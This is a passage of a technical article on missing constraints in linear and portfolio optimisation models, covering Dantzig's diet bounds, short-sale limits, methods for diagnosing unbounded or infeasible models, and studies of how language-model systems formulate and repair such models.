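- subject to 150b + 150m + 75p ≤ 1,500 (calories)
- b ≥ 0, m ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0

Only calories are limited, so we compare foods by their dry weight per calorie, which is 0.60 grams for bran, 0.50 for molasses and about 0.27 for potatoes. Replacing molasses or potatoes with the same number of calories from bran increases the total dry weight, so the best plan is all bran. The table shows the effect of adding upper limits.

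| Upper limits | Bran | Molasses | Potatoes | Total dry weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 g | 0 g | 0 g | 900 g |
| Bran 100 g | 100 g | 900 g | 0 g | 765 g |
| Bran 100 g, molasses 100 g | 100 g | 100 g | 1,600 g | 485 g |

The limit on bran frees 1,350 calories, and molasses is the best remaining use for all of them. The objective falls by only 15%, because molasses is almost as good as bran by this measure. Dantzig likewise explained his fourth diet by saying that the two foods apparently had quite similar nutritional contents. When we limit molasses too, the plan switches to 1.6 kilograms of potatoes.

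Each limited food also stays at its limit. The same thing happens in NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a small published model that minimises cost. Its optimal diet has 10 servings of milk and 10 of bread, the most it allows of either, and 1.94 servings of corn. The shadow prices of the milk and bread limits are not zero, so raising either limit would reduce the cost further. These two limits determine most of the diet.

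Dantzig and Johnson write that upper bounds bring more activities into the solution because "the favored activities are not allowed to carry the whole load". Dantzig's real model probably had nutrient requirements as well as the calorie limit, so dry weight per calorie would not have determined the order of the foods by itself. But each run could reveal only the foods that were most attractive at the time. A food with a missing limit could stay out of the diet, unnoticed, until he had restricted the foods ranked above it. With more than 500 foods on the list, he might have needed many more evenings to find all the missing limits.

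A general limit on how many calories any one food could supply would have worked faster. With a cap of 300 of the 1,500 calories, a diet that used the whole allowance would need at least five foods. This would have cut the bran and the molasses in a single run. It would have done much less about the bouillon. If the calorie limit stopped the second diet at 200 cubes, the cap would still have allowed 40 cubes a day. Ruling those out requires a separate limit on salt.

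Dantzig limited the bouillon cubes rather than total salt, so another very salty food could have replaced them. A maximum for total salt would have covered all such foods with one constraint, although he would have needed the salt content of more than 500 foods.

### The origin of upper bounds

Dantzig writes that the limit of three bouillon cubes was "how upper bounds on variables in linear programming first began". The claim rests on his own recollection, and the idea of a bounded variable is older. Isegoria's *George Dantzig explains how linear programming began* quotes him as saying that part of his doctoral thesis dealt with what he would later call a linear program whose variables lay between zero and one. The diet may still have been the first time anyone added an upper bound to a practical linear model to correct a bad solution.

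Limiting every food from the start would have been difficult. Dantzig and Johnson explain that the customary method was to add one equation and one extra variable to the model for each upper bound. Dantzig's diet would have needed more than 500 additional equations. Even in 1957, they considered standard methods impractical for systems much larger than 200 equations.

In *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1955) published short-cut methods for large models with special structures. Dantzig and Johnson (1957) explain the upper-bound method with a small example. The ordinary simplex method holds most variables at zero and changes one of them at a time. The upper-bound method can also hold variables at their upper bounds. It raises a variable until that variable or another reaches a bound. The bounds then need no equations of their own,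 so a modeller can limit every variable with little extra computation.

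## Investment portfolios without a limit on negative holdings

A portfolio model can go wrong because it lacks a lower limit of zero on its holdings, just as Dantzig's diets went wrong because his model lacked upper limits on some foods. The missing limit is harder to notice here than in a model that produces a negative number of stools, because an investor can hold a negative amount of a share.

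Investors create negative holdings by short selling. They borrow shares, sell them, and later buy the same number to return to the lender. They gain if the price has fallen and lose if it has risen. In the meantime, they can use the cash from the sale to buy more of other assets. Kercheval and Sowunmi (2026), in *The Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio in a One-Factor Market*, note that real portfolios often have to be long-only, meaning free of negative holdings, because short positions are complicated and costly. If a fund's rules forbid short selling, a model that permits it has an omitted constraint, though the same model may be complete for a hedge fund.

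### The mean-variance model

The economist Harry Markowitz introduced the mean-variance model in 1952. It weighs a portfolio's expected return against its risk, for which it uses the variance of the return (the square of the volatility). Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022), in *Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors*, write it as maximising the expected return subject to a limit on the variance. Another common form subtracts a penalty for risk:

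- maximise μ·w − (γ/2) wᵀΣw
- subject to w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 (budget)
- w ≥ 0 (no short selling)

The weights w are the fractions of the investor's capital in each asset, and μ lists the expected returns. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair moves together, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. The objective value is the risk-free return that the investor would find just as good as the portfolio, so we can state losses in percentage points a year.

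### A one-point error, with and without the sign condition

Two hypothetical assets, A and B, each have a volatility of 20%. Their correlation is 0.99, where 1 would mean that they move together exactly. Their true expected returns are equal, so the best portfolio is an even split, which is slightly less risky than either asset alone. But an analyst estimates that A will return one percentage point more than B. The investor's risk aversion is 3.

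Write the weights as ½ + t and ½ − t, which satisfy the budget constraint for any t. With volatility σ and correlation ρ, the portfolio's variance is

σ²[(1 + ρ)/2 + 2(1 − ρ)t²].

Compared with an even split, the estimated return is higher by Δμ × t, where Δμ is the estimated gap between the returns. The risk penalty is higher by γσ²(1 − ρ)t². The difference between the two is greatest where its derivative is zero, which gives

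t = Δμ / (2γσ²(1 − ρ)) = 0.01 / (2 × 3 × 0.04 × 0.01) ≈ 4.17.

The weights are therefore about 467% in A and −367% in B. An investor with $100,000 would sell $367,000 of borrowed B shares and own $467,000 of A. If the model requires non-negative weights, t cannot exceed ½, and the solver puts 100% in A.

Because the true returns are equal, the investor earns no extra return, and the loss is the extra risk penalty, γσ²(1 − ρ)t². This is 2.08% a year without the sign condition and 0.03% with it, a ratio of about 69. The solver's estimate has the extreme portfolio beating an even split by 2.08 percentage points, because at the optimum the estimated extra return is exactly twice the extra penalty. The two huge positions nearly cancel, so volatility rises only from just under 20% to about 23%, which gives the investor little warning.

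Omitting the limit does no harm if the estimates are right, because the solver then returns the even split. The damage comes from combining the missing limit with errors in the estimates, just as the workshop's missing demand limit multiplied the loss from a misread profit. In a related result, *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) shows that, for portfolios that only minimise variance, the loss from errors in the covariance matrix is an exact quadratic function of the shift in the weights.

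The correlation decides how much the missing condition matters. The table keeps the error at one percentage point.

| Correlation | Weights without the sign condition | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 58%, 42% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 92%, 8% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 0.95 | 133%, −33% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| 0.99 | 467%, −367% | 2.08% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 4,217%, −4,117% | 20.83% | 0.003% |

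Below a correlation of about 0.92, the sign condition is slack, and omitting it changes nothing. Above that, as the correlation rises, the loss from a one-point error shrinks with the condition and grows without it. When the assets are close substitutes, it hardly matters which one a long-only investor owns. But if shorting is allowed, buying one and shorting the other looks almost riskless, so the solver takes enormous positions in both. At a correlation of exactly 1, the trade has no risk in the model, and the model is unbounded. With the sign condition, the loss from a one-point error never exceeds 0.25% a year at any correlation.

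An error of one point would be ordinary here. The yearly difference between the two returns has a volatility of about 2.8%, so its average over eight independent years has a standard error of one point. The gap between two very similar assets is easier to estimate, which makes the last row of the table less likely than it looks. If the analyst knows the risks exactly and estimates the gap from T years of returns, the correlation cancels out of the average loss, which is 1/(2γT) without the sign condition. This loss is 2.08% with eight years of data and 0.21% with 80 years.

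### Unstable weights and stable results

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, compared the same two models, using algebra for the one with only a budget constraint and computation for the one that also required nonnegative holdings. In the first, a portfolio's weights, expected return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to the expected returns of single assets. In the second, the weights were still extremely sensitive but the portfolio's return was not. A surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half the securities from the portfolio but hardly changed its expected return or standard deviation.

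The two-asset example behaves the same way. With the sign condition in place, the portfolio switches from all B to all A when the estimated gap moves from −0.12 to +0.12 percentage points. The investor replaces the whole portfolio with a nearly identical investment.

Banning negative holdings limits the damage but doesn't make the portfolio stable. In *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios*, Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026) simulated a long-only investor who holds two assets with a correlation of 0.99 and volatilities in the ratio 0.99 to 1. Every day, the investor re-estimates the risks from the last 63 days of returns and chooses the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. On average, the weights changed by a total of 14% of the portfolio each day. But even holding only the more volatile asset would raise the variance by only about 2%. The instability would cost this investor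 mainly in trading fees, which the model leaves out.

### Why a wrong constraint can reduce risk

Requiring non-negative holdings can help even investors who are free to sell short. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, set out to explain why empirical evidence often suggested that forbidding short positions reduces risk, when it should increase risk if the truly best portfolio contains large short positions.

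Their explanation rests on an equivalence. The long-only portfolio with the lowest estimated variance is also the lowest-variance portfolio without a sign condition, for an altered covariance matrix. The alteration lowers the covariances of the assets that the constraint holds at zero. (A later note by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang corrects the proof of a different proposition in the paper.)

Two more invented assets illustrate this, with estimated volatilities of 20% and 25% and an estimated correlation of 0.95. Without the sign condition, the lowest-variance portfolio has 200% in the first asset and −100% in the second, with a reported volatility of 18%. With the condition, it has 100% in the first asset and a volatility of 20%. Lowering the covariance from 0.0475 to 0.04 and the second asset's variance from 0.0625 to 0.0475 gives the same long-only portfolio without the sign condition. The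 condition therefore has the same effect as lowering the risk estimates that made the short position look attractive.

The constraint reduces volatility only if the true correlation is below about 0.91. If it is 0.8, the portfolio with the short position has a volatility of 25% instead of the reported 18%, and the long-only portfolio still has 20%. If the estimate of 0.95 is right, the constraint raises volatility by two percentage points.

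In a large portfolio, the assets that receive negative weights tend to be those with the highest estimated covariances. The highest of many noisy estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, so these covariances are probably overestimated. Forbidding negative weights can therefore lead to a safer portfolio even when the investor is allowed to take negative positions.

### When extreme weights are right

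Large short positions can also be correct. Green and Hollifield (1992), in *When Will Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Be Well Diversified?*, argue that extreme weights arise because a single factor, roughly the movement of the whole market, dominates share returns. Spreading money over many shares averages out the risks specific to each company but does not remove the market risk. To remove it, an investor has to buy one group of shares and short another, which takes extreme positions. Green and Hollifield think sampling error is an unlikely cause of the extreme weights.

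Suppose that 1,000 stocks fall into two equal groups. When the market moves by 1%, stocks in the first group move by 0.8% on average and stocks in the second by 1.2%. A portfolio with 300% in the first group and −200% in the second has no market risk, because 3 × 0.8 = 2 × 1.2. If the market has a volatility of 15% and each stock has a further stock-specific volatility of 30%, this portfolio has a volatility of 4.8%. The long-only portfolio with the lowest volatility, 12.1%, holds only stocks in the first group. The short position does not come from estimation error, because all the inputs in this example are known exactly.

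Kercheval and Sowunmi make the argument rigorous for markets with one factor. In their example of 5,000 assets with known risks, the lowest-variance portfolio has negative weights on about a third of them. The long-only version is also extreme, because it holds only 319 of the assets. They prove that when every asset tends to move with the market and their sensitivities to it follow a continuous distribution, the share of assets in the long-only portfolio shrinks towards zero as the number of assets grows.

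Short positions don't depend on a single factor either. In *Impossible Frontiers*, Brennan and Lo (2008) construct three assets with expected returns of 10%, 14% and 18% and volatilities of 15%, 20% and 25%. The lowest-variance portfolio has weights of 109%, −59% and 50%. Every efficient portfolio, meaning one whose expected return no other portfolio can match at lower risk, has short positions of at least 5% in total. Brennan and Lo prove that, for covariance matrices drawn at random, the probability that every efficient portfolio has a short position approaches 1 as the number of assets grows. This result applies to real markets only to the extent that random draws represent them. They also find the pattern in US stock returns, but they had to estimate the risks, so estimation error may have contributed.

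An extreme answer therefore does not prove that a constraint is missing. If asset A in the first example really returned one percentage point more than B, weights of 467% and −367% would be the best choice for an investor who could short freely. Ruling out negative weights would then cost that investor 1.61% a year. The solver gives the same output whether or not a constraint is missing, so the modeller has to find out separately whether the investor may sell short and how reliable the estimated return difference is.

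Grauer (2009), in *Extreme mean-variance solutions*, argues that modelling the problem with only a budget constraint plays a more fundamental role in producing extreme portfolios than estimation error, the usual explanation. As evidence, Grauer reports that investors miss very profitable opportunities if they omit short-sale constraints, ignore variables that help predict returns and do not specify their risk tolerance. Because this finding combines three faults, it does not show how much omitting short-sale constraints contributes.

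### Better estimates and partial limits

The benefit of the long-only rule that Jagannathan and Ma explained seems to shrink as estimates improve. Ammon and Heinz (2026), in *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, tested ten ways of forecasting the covariance matrix on an average of 445 stocks from the S&P 500. Each month from 1990 to early 2025, they built the lowest-variance portfolio from the previous ten years of data and recorded its later performance. The long-only rule raised volatility under all ten methods, from 9.13% to 9.60% with the best one. All ten methods already reduce noise in the estimates, so the constraint has less to correct.

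Those figures leave out trading costs. Under the best method, the portfolio with short positions had a monthly turnover of 158%, against 43% for the long-only one. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, trading would cost about 3.8% a year with short positions and 1.0% without them. That difference would more than cancel the higher average return of the portfolio with short positions, which was 10.80% against 9.05%.

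*Asset Allocation and Risk Assessment with Gross Exposure Constraints for Vast Portfolios* (Fan, Zhang and Yu, 2008) proposes allowing some short selling but limiting gross exposure, which is the sum of all the weights with minus signs ignored. The variance formula multiplies each entry of the covariance matrix by two weights. If no entry is wrong by more than e, the estimated variance is wrong by at most e times the square of the gross exposure. A long-only portfolio has a gross exposure of 1. The best unconstrained portfolios in Ammon and Heinz's test averaged 4.55, for which the maximum error is about 21 times as large.

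Fan and colleagues show that a limit on gross exposure stops estimation errors from accumulating, and that a strict ban on short selling leaves a portfolio not diversified enough. Ammon and Heinz also tested a gross exposure limit of 1.6, which permits short positions totalling up to 30% of the portfolio's value, along with limits on turnover and on each stock. For the simplest of their ten methods, volatility was 13.08% with no short selling, 12.01% with these limits and 11.44% with only the budget constraint. The portfolio with these limits achieved about two-thirds of the budget-only portfolio's reduction in volatility, with little more than a third of its gross exposure.

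## Finding the missing limit when a solver reports an unbounded model

In the two-asset portfolio model, the solver returns absurd weights with the status "optimal" at a correlation of 0.999. It reports an unbounded model only when the correlation is exactly 1. The unbounded report is more useful because the modeller then knows that something is wrong. For this reason, McCarl's *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (1998) counts unbounded and infeasible models as typically the easy cases, and finite but unrealistic answers as the harder ones. But even when the solver reports that a model is unbounded, it does not identify the missing limit.

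### What the solver returns

When a model is unbounded, the solver can return a direction of endless improvement, such as "one more chair" when the workshop model has neither the wood nor the labour limit. This direction doesn't identify the missing limit, because a limit on wood, labour or chair sales would stop the improvement. Any constraint that blocks the direction makes the unbounded message disappear, even if it isn't the one that was missing. If the modeller guesses that sales are the problem and caps chairs at 500, the solver returns 40 tables and 500 chairs, worth $16,600, with the status "optimal", although the model still has no wood or labour limit.

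MOSEK suggests two changes to its seven-variable example, either of which would block the direction: adding a lower bound on a variable that falls by one with every step, or increasing that variable's objective coefficient. The coefficient is 1,000 and each step gains 100 overall, so raising it to 1,100 would cancel the gain. MOSEK warns that the altered model may still fail for a different reason, and treats the direction as a hint about where to look. It also advises checking for missing bounds and constraints, such as a non-negativity bound that was never declared.

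FICO's *Unboundedness*, a manual page for another commercial solver, lists missing constraints and wrong signs on coefficients as the typical causes. A modeller should first check that the objective is not being maximised when it should be minimised. Stigler's diet model would be unbounded if its cost were maximised, because the cost could rise without limit.

### Listing the constraints that conflict

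When a model is infeasible, a solver can list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, called an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS). No plan satisfies the whole set, but if we remove any one constraint, some plan satisfies the rest.

*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes the deletion filter, a simple way to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The filter removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if the rest of the model is feasible without it. It needs only one pass through the constraints.

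Suppose the workshop signs a contract for at least 90 chairs a week but has only 80 boards. Removing the labour limit leaves the model infeasible, so that limit stays out. Removing the wood limit makes the model feasible, so that limit goes back in. After testing all six constraints, the filter has kept the contract, the wood limit and the condition x ≥ 0. The last is kept because, without it, making −10 tables would release the ten missing boards.

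The list doesn't show whether the contract or the stock of wood is wrong. But if the model was feasible until someone mistyped one constraint, that constraint must be on the list, because the others don't conflict. The filter can't find an omitted constraint in this way, because it can only test constraints that the model contains. Infeasibility can also result from an omission, for example if the workshop can buy extra boards but the model has no variable for buying them. The list then shows only where the shortage appears.

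### "Dual infeasible" and "infeasible or unbounded"

Some solvers, such as MOSEK, report an unbounded model as "dual infeasible". Every linear model has a dual, a second model whose variables are prices for the first model's constraints. The workshop's prices of $10 an hour and $20 a board set an upper bound on its profit. An unbounded model has no such bound, so no suitable prices exist and the dual has no feasible solution.

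That status does not prove that the model is unbounded. Suppose the workshop model lacks the wood and labour limits but includes a promise to make 50 tables and a demand limit of 40 tables. Making more chairs still adds profit without approaching any limit, so the dual is infeasible. But no plan can satisfy both table constraints, so the model is infeasible rather than unbounded.

The message "infeasible or unbounded" usually comes from presolve, the stage in which a solver simplifies the model before running its main algorithm. Presolve may find a variable that adds profit and that no constraint limits. The model is then unbounded if any feasible plan exists, but presolve has not yet checked whether one does, so the solver reports both possibilities. The modeller can find out which applies by deleting the objective and solving again. If the solver then finds a feasible plan, the original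 model was unbounded.

*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for language models that formulate optimisation problems, audited the reference answers of *ORThought* (2025), an earlier benchmark and modelling system for logistics. Sixteen answers had the status "optimal" but no objective value. To distinguish infeasible problems from unbounded ones, *ASTOR* switched off dual reductions, the presolve steps that rely on the objective. Several of the sixteen problems were infeasible, and at least one was unbounded. A language model that correctly reported a problem as unbounded could have been marked wrong.

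### Adding very large bounds

McCarl and Spreen find the cause of an unbounded model by making it bounded on purpose. In the later version by McCarl, the procedure has five steps:

1. Add a very large upper bound to every variable that improves the objective and has no upper bound already. McCarl and Spreen suggest about 1,000 times the largest value expected.
2. Solve the model.
3. Check whether any of the added bounds is binding, and stop if none is.
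4. List every variable with a huge value, including those without an added bound, and examine the constraints that connect them.
5. Correct the mistake and repeat, in case there is another.

McCarl and Spreen demonstrate the method on this model:

- maximise 3X₁ − X₂ + X₃
- subject to X₁ − X₂ ≤ 0
- X₃ ≤ 50
- X₁ ≥ 0, X₂ ≥ 0 and X₃ ≥ 0

A business buys X₂ units of material at $1 each and turns them into X₁ units of a product that sells for $3. Each unit earns $2 and nothing limits the number of units, so the model is unbounded. If the modeller adds the bound X₁ ≤ 100,000, the solver returns X₁ = X₂ = 100,000 and X₃ = 50, for a profit of $200,050. X₃ has an ordinary value, so the modeller can ignore it. Each unit of product needs a unit of material, so X₂ is huge even though the modeller added no bound to it.

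The modeller still has to work out what is missing, which could be a limit on sales or on the supply of material. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a newsletter article by McCarl, adds that the model may omit a real fall in price or rise in cost as volume grows. When McCarl ran nearly the same example through CPLEX, the solver marked only X₂ as unbounded, although the mistake could equally be in X₁.

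Upper bounds alone would not work for the workshop's stools. Each stool the workshop "unmakes" adds $5 to profit, so the model remains unbounded even with caps on tables and chairs. To cover this case, GAMS also requires a large negative lower bound on any variable that can be negative, has no lower bound and reduces profit as it grows.

McCarl also applies the method to a model of two farms that grow crops and feed cattle. To make the model unbounded, McCarl removed the limits on rented land and entered one farm's cattle price in cents instead of dollars. When McCarl then added bounds of one million, cattle feeding on that farm reached its bound, and the farm's crop area and rented land also became very large. The cause could have been the price, the sale weight of the cattle or the missing rental limits.

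McCarl notes that the problem would disappear if the sale weight were in hundredweight. Correcting the price has the same effect, because it also divides the revenue by 100. The rental limits would still be missing, but the solver would no longer report an unbounded model. So a modeller who corrects a wrong number can remove the only warning of a missing limit.

In McCarl's experience, a modeller may need to inspect only five or six variables and constraints in a model with thousands of variables and equations. Bounding only the total profit is quicker, but it shows one cause at a time.

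### Checking signs before solving

Some unbounded models are recognisable before anyone solves them. McCarl and Spreen look for a variable that earns revenue and relaxes every constraint it appears in. In algebraic terms, it has:

- a positive coefficient in the objective
- only negative or zero coefficients in constraints of the form "at most"
- only positive or zero coefficients in constraints of the form "at least"
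- zero coefficients in all equations.

We apply the check to the stools by counting unmade stools as a separate, non-negative variable. This variable earns $5 and has a coefficient of −1 in both the labour and wood constraints, so the check flags it. If making a stool earned $20, the model would still be unbounded, but the check would find nothing, because unmaking a stool would then cost money.

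The check also misses McCarl and Spreen's own example. X₁ earns revenue but uses material, which X₂ supplies at a cost, so profit is unlimited only when both variables increase together. McCarl and Spreen acknowledge that no simple rule works when a variable's coefficients have mixed signs. The check can therefore prove that a feasible model is unbounded, but failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that the model is bounded.

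### Bounds left in the model

The added bounds are safe only while the modeller remembers that they are artificial. If someone adds z ≥ −1,000 to diagnose the stool model and leaves it in, the solver reports a profit of $37,600 as optimal. It no longer reports that the model is unbounded, even though the real limit is still missing.

The reported profit depends on where the floor is.

| Floor on stools | Tables, chairs | Reported profit |
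|---|---|---|
| None | No best plan | Unbounded |
| −1,000 | 20, 1,060 | $37,600 |
| −100 | 20, 160 | $6,100 |
| −10 | 20, 70 | $2,950 |
| 0 (correct) | 20, 60 | $2,600 |

A floor of −10 damages the plan least but is the hardest to notice, because the resulting profit is only 13% above the true maximum and a manager could easily take it for good news. This is one reason to choose unrealistically large bounds for diagnosis.

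Before accepting an answer, the modeller can check whether an artificial bound is binding. Here the floor has a shadow price of $35, so the profit depends on it. A slack artificial bound is harmless in a linear model, but not necessarily in one with whole-number variables.

### How language-model systems use solver messages

*OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) describes an early system in which several language-model agents formulate and solve a problem together. It points out that an unbounded result may mean the formulation accidentally omits a constraint. Later systems respond to unbounded results in very different ways.

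*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) sends the solver's message and the code back to the language model, which tries again up to a set number of times. Xie reports that one or two retries resolve most failures, but does not give a separate rate for unbounded models. The loop ends when the solver returns an optimal solution, so adding z ≥ −1,000 would end it just as adding z ≥ 0 would. ORPilot also interviews the user before formulating the model. That seems the better protection against omitting implicit constraints, since the user may be the only one who knows the missing limit.

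*ORThought* repairs code only when it fails to execute properly. If the solver reports an unbounded model, the system counts the run as successful and stops.

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the requirements from a problem description and checks whether the model and code contain each one. The system doesn't use the solver's status to look for errors, so it can find an omission even when the solver reports an optimal solution. On six benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of a simple formulation method from 44.8% to 64.9% and made only 0.6% of the already correct answers wrong. However, it accepts requirements only from the description, so it can't supply a limit that the description doesn't state.

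The main tests of model repair concentrate on infeasibility. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) plants ten types of error in supply-chain models. Nine make the model infeasible, and one distorts the costs so that the optimal plan is unreasonable. None makes the model unbounded. The language model making the repairs can relax or remove constraints and change bounds, limits and objective coefficients, but it cannot add a constraint. It could therefore restore a missing sign condition by changing a bound, but it could not restore a missing labour limit.

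One of the planted errors deletes the term for arriving goods from a site's inventory equations. Orders then never arrive, so the model becomes infeasible. Omitting part of a constraint can make a feasible model infeasible, although omitting a whole constraint can't. On average, the 22 general-purpose models that Ao and colleagues tested repaired only 3.7% of these cases. Across all error types, they made 27.6% of the faulty optimisation models solvable, and 21.3% both solvable and operationally reasonable. A small model trained for the task met both criteria in 81.7% of cases.

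*ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) is a larger collection, with 5,362 repair problems. Each planted error must make the model infeasible, and the altered constraint must appear in the conflicting set. These rules give every problem a checkable answer but exclude unbounded models. On linear models, a small trained model repaired 95.3% of cases within five steps, compared with 92.4% for the best general-purpose model.

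These tests matter for omissions because an easy way to make an infeasible model feasible is to remove or weaken a correct constraint. In *OptiRepair*, roughly one in four repairs that made a model solvable broke a basic rule of supply-chain management. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an unsolvable colouring problem in which neighbouring points must have different colours. The language model weakened this rule and returned an invalid answer when it was told only that no solution existed, but it kept the rule and correctly reported that the problem was infeasible when it received the minimal set of conflicting constraints.

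Rewriting the whole model is even riskier. In *ORLoopBench*, Ao and colleagues had language models regenerate faulty optimisation models with whole-number variables. GPT-5.4 produced a model that solved to "optimal" in 90% of cases, but only 28.2% preserved the correct objective. Newer language models may do better, but the gap shows that an "optimal" status is weak evidence of a correct repair.

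Like the filter, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses deletion. It removes blocks of constraints to see which removal restores a solution, then passes that information to the language model. In one scheduling case, this led to a correct repair where the language model's own review had misdiagnosed the error. But in another case, a rule was missing rather than wrong, and none of the system's checks detected it.

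No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often language models repair unbounded optimisation models. Such a study would have to check whether the language model restored the missing limit, because an arbitrary bound is enough to make the solver report an "optimal" status.

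## How often language models leave constraints out

The repair tests start from optimisation models that researchers broke on purpose, so they do not show how often language models omit constraints when they write a model themselves. Several groups have studied this by collecting failed formulations and sorting them by cause. In the more recent counts, constraint errors are among the most common. Most counts put missing and wrong constraints in the same category, so it is much less clear how many of these errors are omissions.

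### An early count

AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues sorted the failures of OptiMUS, their GPT-4-based system, into three groups. They used three benchmarks: NL4OPT, with 1,101 easy linear problems; NLP4LP, with 67 problems from textbooks and lecture notes; and ComplexOR, from which they took 21 harder problems.

| Cause of failure | NL4OPT | NLP4LP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect model | 43.0% | 53.8% | 62.5% |
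| Missing or wrong constraints | 36.0% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Coding errors | 21.0% | 30.8% | 24.9% |

The middle group appears as "missing constraints" in the paper's table, but the text defines it as missing or wrong constraints. One example is a constraint that a price must not be negative, where the price is a fixed number in the data. In the workshop model, this constraint would be 40 ≥ 0, which rules out no plan. A forgotten labour limit would fall into the same group.

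The percentages are shares of the problems that OptiMUS failed to solve. It solved 78.8% of the NL4OPT problems, so the 36% corresponds to about 8% of all problems in that benchmark. The equivalent figure for the other two benchmarks is about 4%. OptiMUS failed on only about seven of the 21 ComplexOR problems, so the 12.6% is probably a single problem.

The share of failures from each type of error also depends on which errors the system had already fixed. OptiMUS debugs its code, and without this step its accuracy on NL4OPT drops from 78.7% to 72.3%. It returns to the formulation only when the code appears to be correct. Coding errors were therefore more likely to be fixed, which raises the share of constraint errors among the remaining failures.

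Later papers quote these numbers more loosely. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 36.0% and 12.6% as the prevalence of such mistakes "in benchmarks", and counts errors in variable definitions among them. The original paper supports a figure of about 8% for NL4OPT formulations with missing or wrong constraints, but a reader of *Opt-Verifier* could easily conclude that more than a third lacked a constraint.

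### A percentage without a denominator

Liu and colleagues also report their own figures, in which missing constraints account for 37.3% of errors on the 289 NL4Opt problems they used and 20.0% on the 211 more complex problems in Mamo ComplexLP. The table does not give the number of errors or the method that produced them.

The 37.3% is unlikely to be a share of all problems, because even the weakest method in the main comparison failed on only 35.4% of NL4Opt. The same table gives 51.8% for a second type of failure, in which debugging did not correct the model. Counts of 31 and 43 out of 83 would produce these two percentages. An older system called Chain-of-Experts failed on 83 NL4Opt problems in the same experiments, so the percentages may be shares of its failures.

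If those are the failures Liu and colleagues counted, about 11% of NL4Opt formulations had missing constraints. But the match could be a coincidence, because Chain-of-Experts failed on 117 of the Mamo problems, and no whole number of failures out of 117 rounds to 20.0%.

The guess still shows how misleading the shares can be. A fifth of 117 failures is about 23 problems, or 11% of the Mamo set. Omissions would then fall by almost half as a share of failures between the two benchmarks, while the rate of omissions stayed the same. Harder problems produce more errors of every kind, so a smaller share does not mean that language models omit fewer constraints.

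### Rules too obvious to state

The main example in *Opt-Verifier* concerns nine reservoirs linked by canals. Each canal has a maximum capacity, and the task is to find how much water can travel from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8 in a day. The faulty model limits the flow in each canal and rules out negative flows, but it does not require the water entering an intermediate reservoir to equal the water leaving it. This requirement is not in the problem description, since a person would assume that a reservoir cannot pass on water it did not receive.

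Without this constraint, the solver can fill every canal to capacity, so the maximum it returns is the total capacity of the canals leaving reservoir 0. Suppose there is only one route, and its first canal carries 10 units and its second carries 4. The faulty model gives a maximum of 10 units, although only 4 can arrive. If the first canal carries 4 units and the second carries 10, the faulty and correct models both give 4, so the faulty model would pass optimal-value matching.

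When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the standard formulation of a maximum-flow problem, it included the missing constraint, the balance between inflow and outflow. Their system uses this ability to check new formulations. The language model first identifies the type of problem and lists its usual constraints, and the system then compares the new formulation with that list. A language model also judges whether the solution makes sense in the real setting.

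On the maximum-flow problems in Mamo ComplexLP, this raised accuracy from 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 56%. Accuracy rose from 5% to 49% on delivery tours with limited vehicle capacity, and from 81% to 94% on warehouse-location problems. These gains include corrections of every kind, so they do not measure omissions directly. But step-by-step prompting did worst on flows and tours, which both depend on constraints that a description tends to leave out.

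In tour problems, the constraint most often left out is that the route must form a single loop. In one Mamo problem, the task is to find the cheapest tour of five cities. A natural first formulation requires one arrival and one departure for each city. With only those constraints, the cheapest solution is a loop through cities 1, 3 and 4 and a separate loop between cities 2 and 5, at a total cost of 140. This is not a valid tour because the two loops don't connect. The cheapest valid tour costs 159.

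The system in *Opt-Verifier* lists the single-loop requirement as implicit, but the description arguably states it already by asking for a journey that visits each city once and returns to the start. None of the error counts considered here separates stated requirements from implicit ones, and a count that did would need a rule for cases like this.

### Missing constraints and wrong ones

The error analysis in *ORThought* separates omissions from other mistakes by classifying each error as incorrect, missing or spurious (something the language model added that does not belong). It also records whether the error is in the variables, objective, constraints, parameters or code. One failed formulation can contain several errors, and the analysis counts them all.

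*ORThought* compares three methods of using GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, on 457 problems from four benchmarks. One is ordinary step-by-step prompting. Another, Reflexion, lets the model review and correct its work. The third, *ORThought*'s own system, instructs the model to identify the objective, variables and constraints before it writes any mathematics.

Constraints had the most errors under all three methods. Incorrect elements outnumbered missing ones in every part of the formulation, so the language model in these tests usually wrote something for each requirement but often got it wrong.

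*ORThought*'s system solved 74% of the problems, about 55 more than step-by-step prompting, which solved 62%. It made fewer errors in variables, objectives and code, but the number of missing elements hardly differed between methods. If this pattern continues, omissions will make up a growing share of errors as methods improve. Asking a model to list the constraints may make each listed constraint more accurate without making the list complete.

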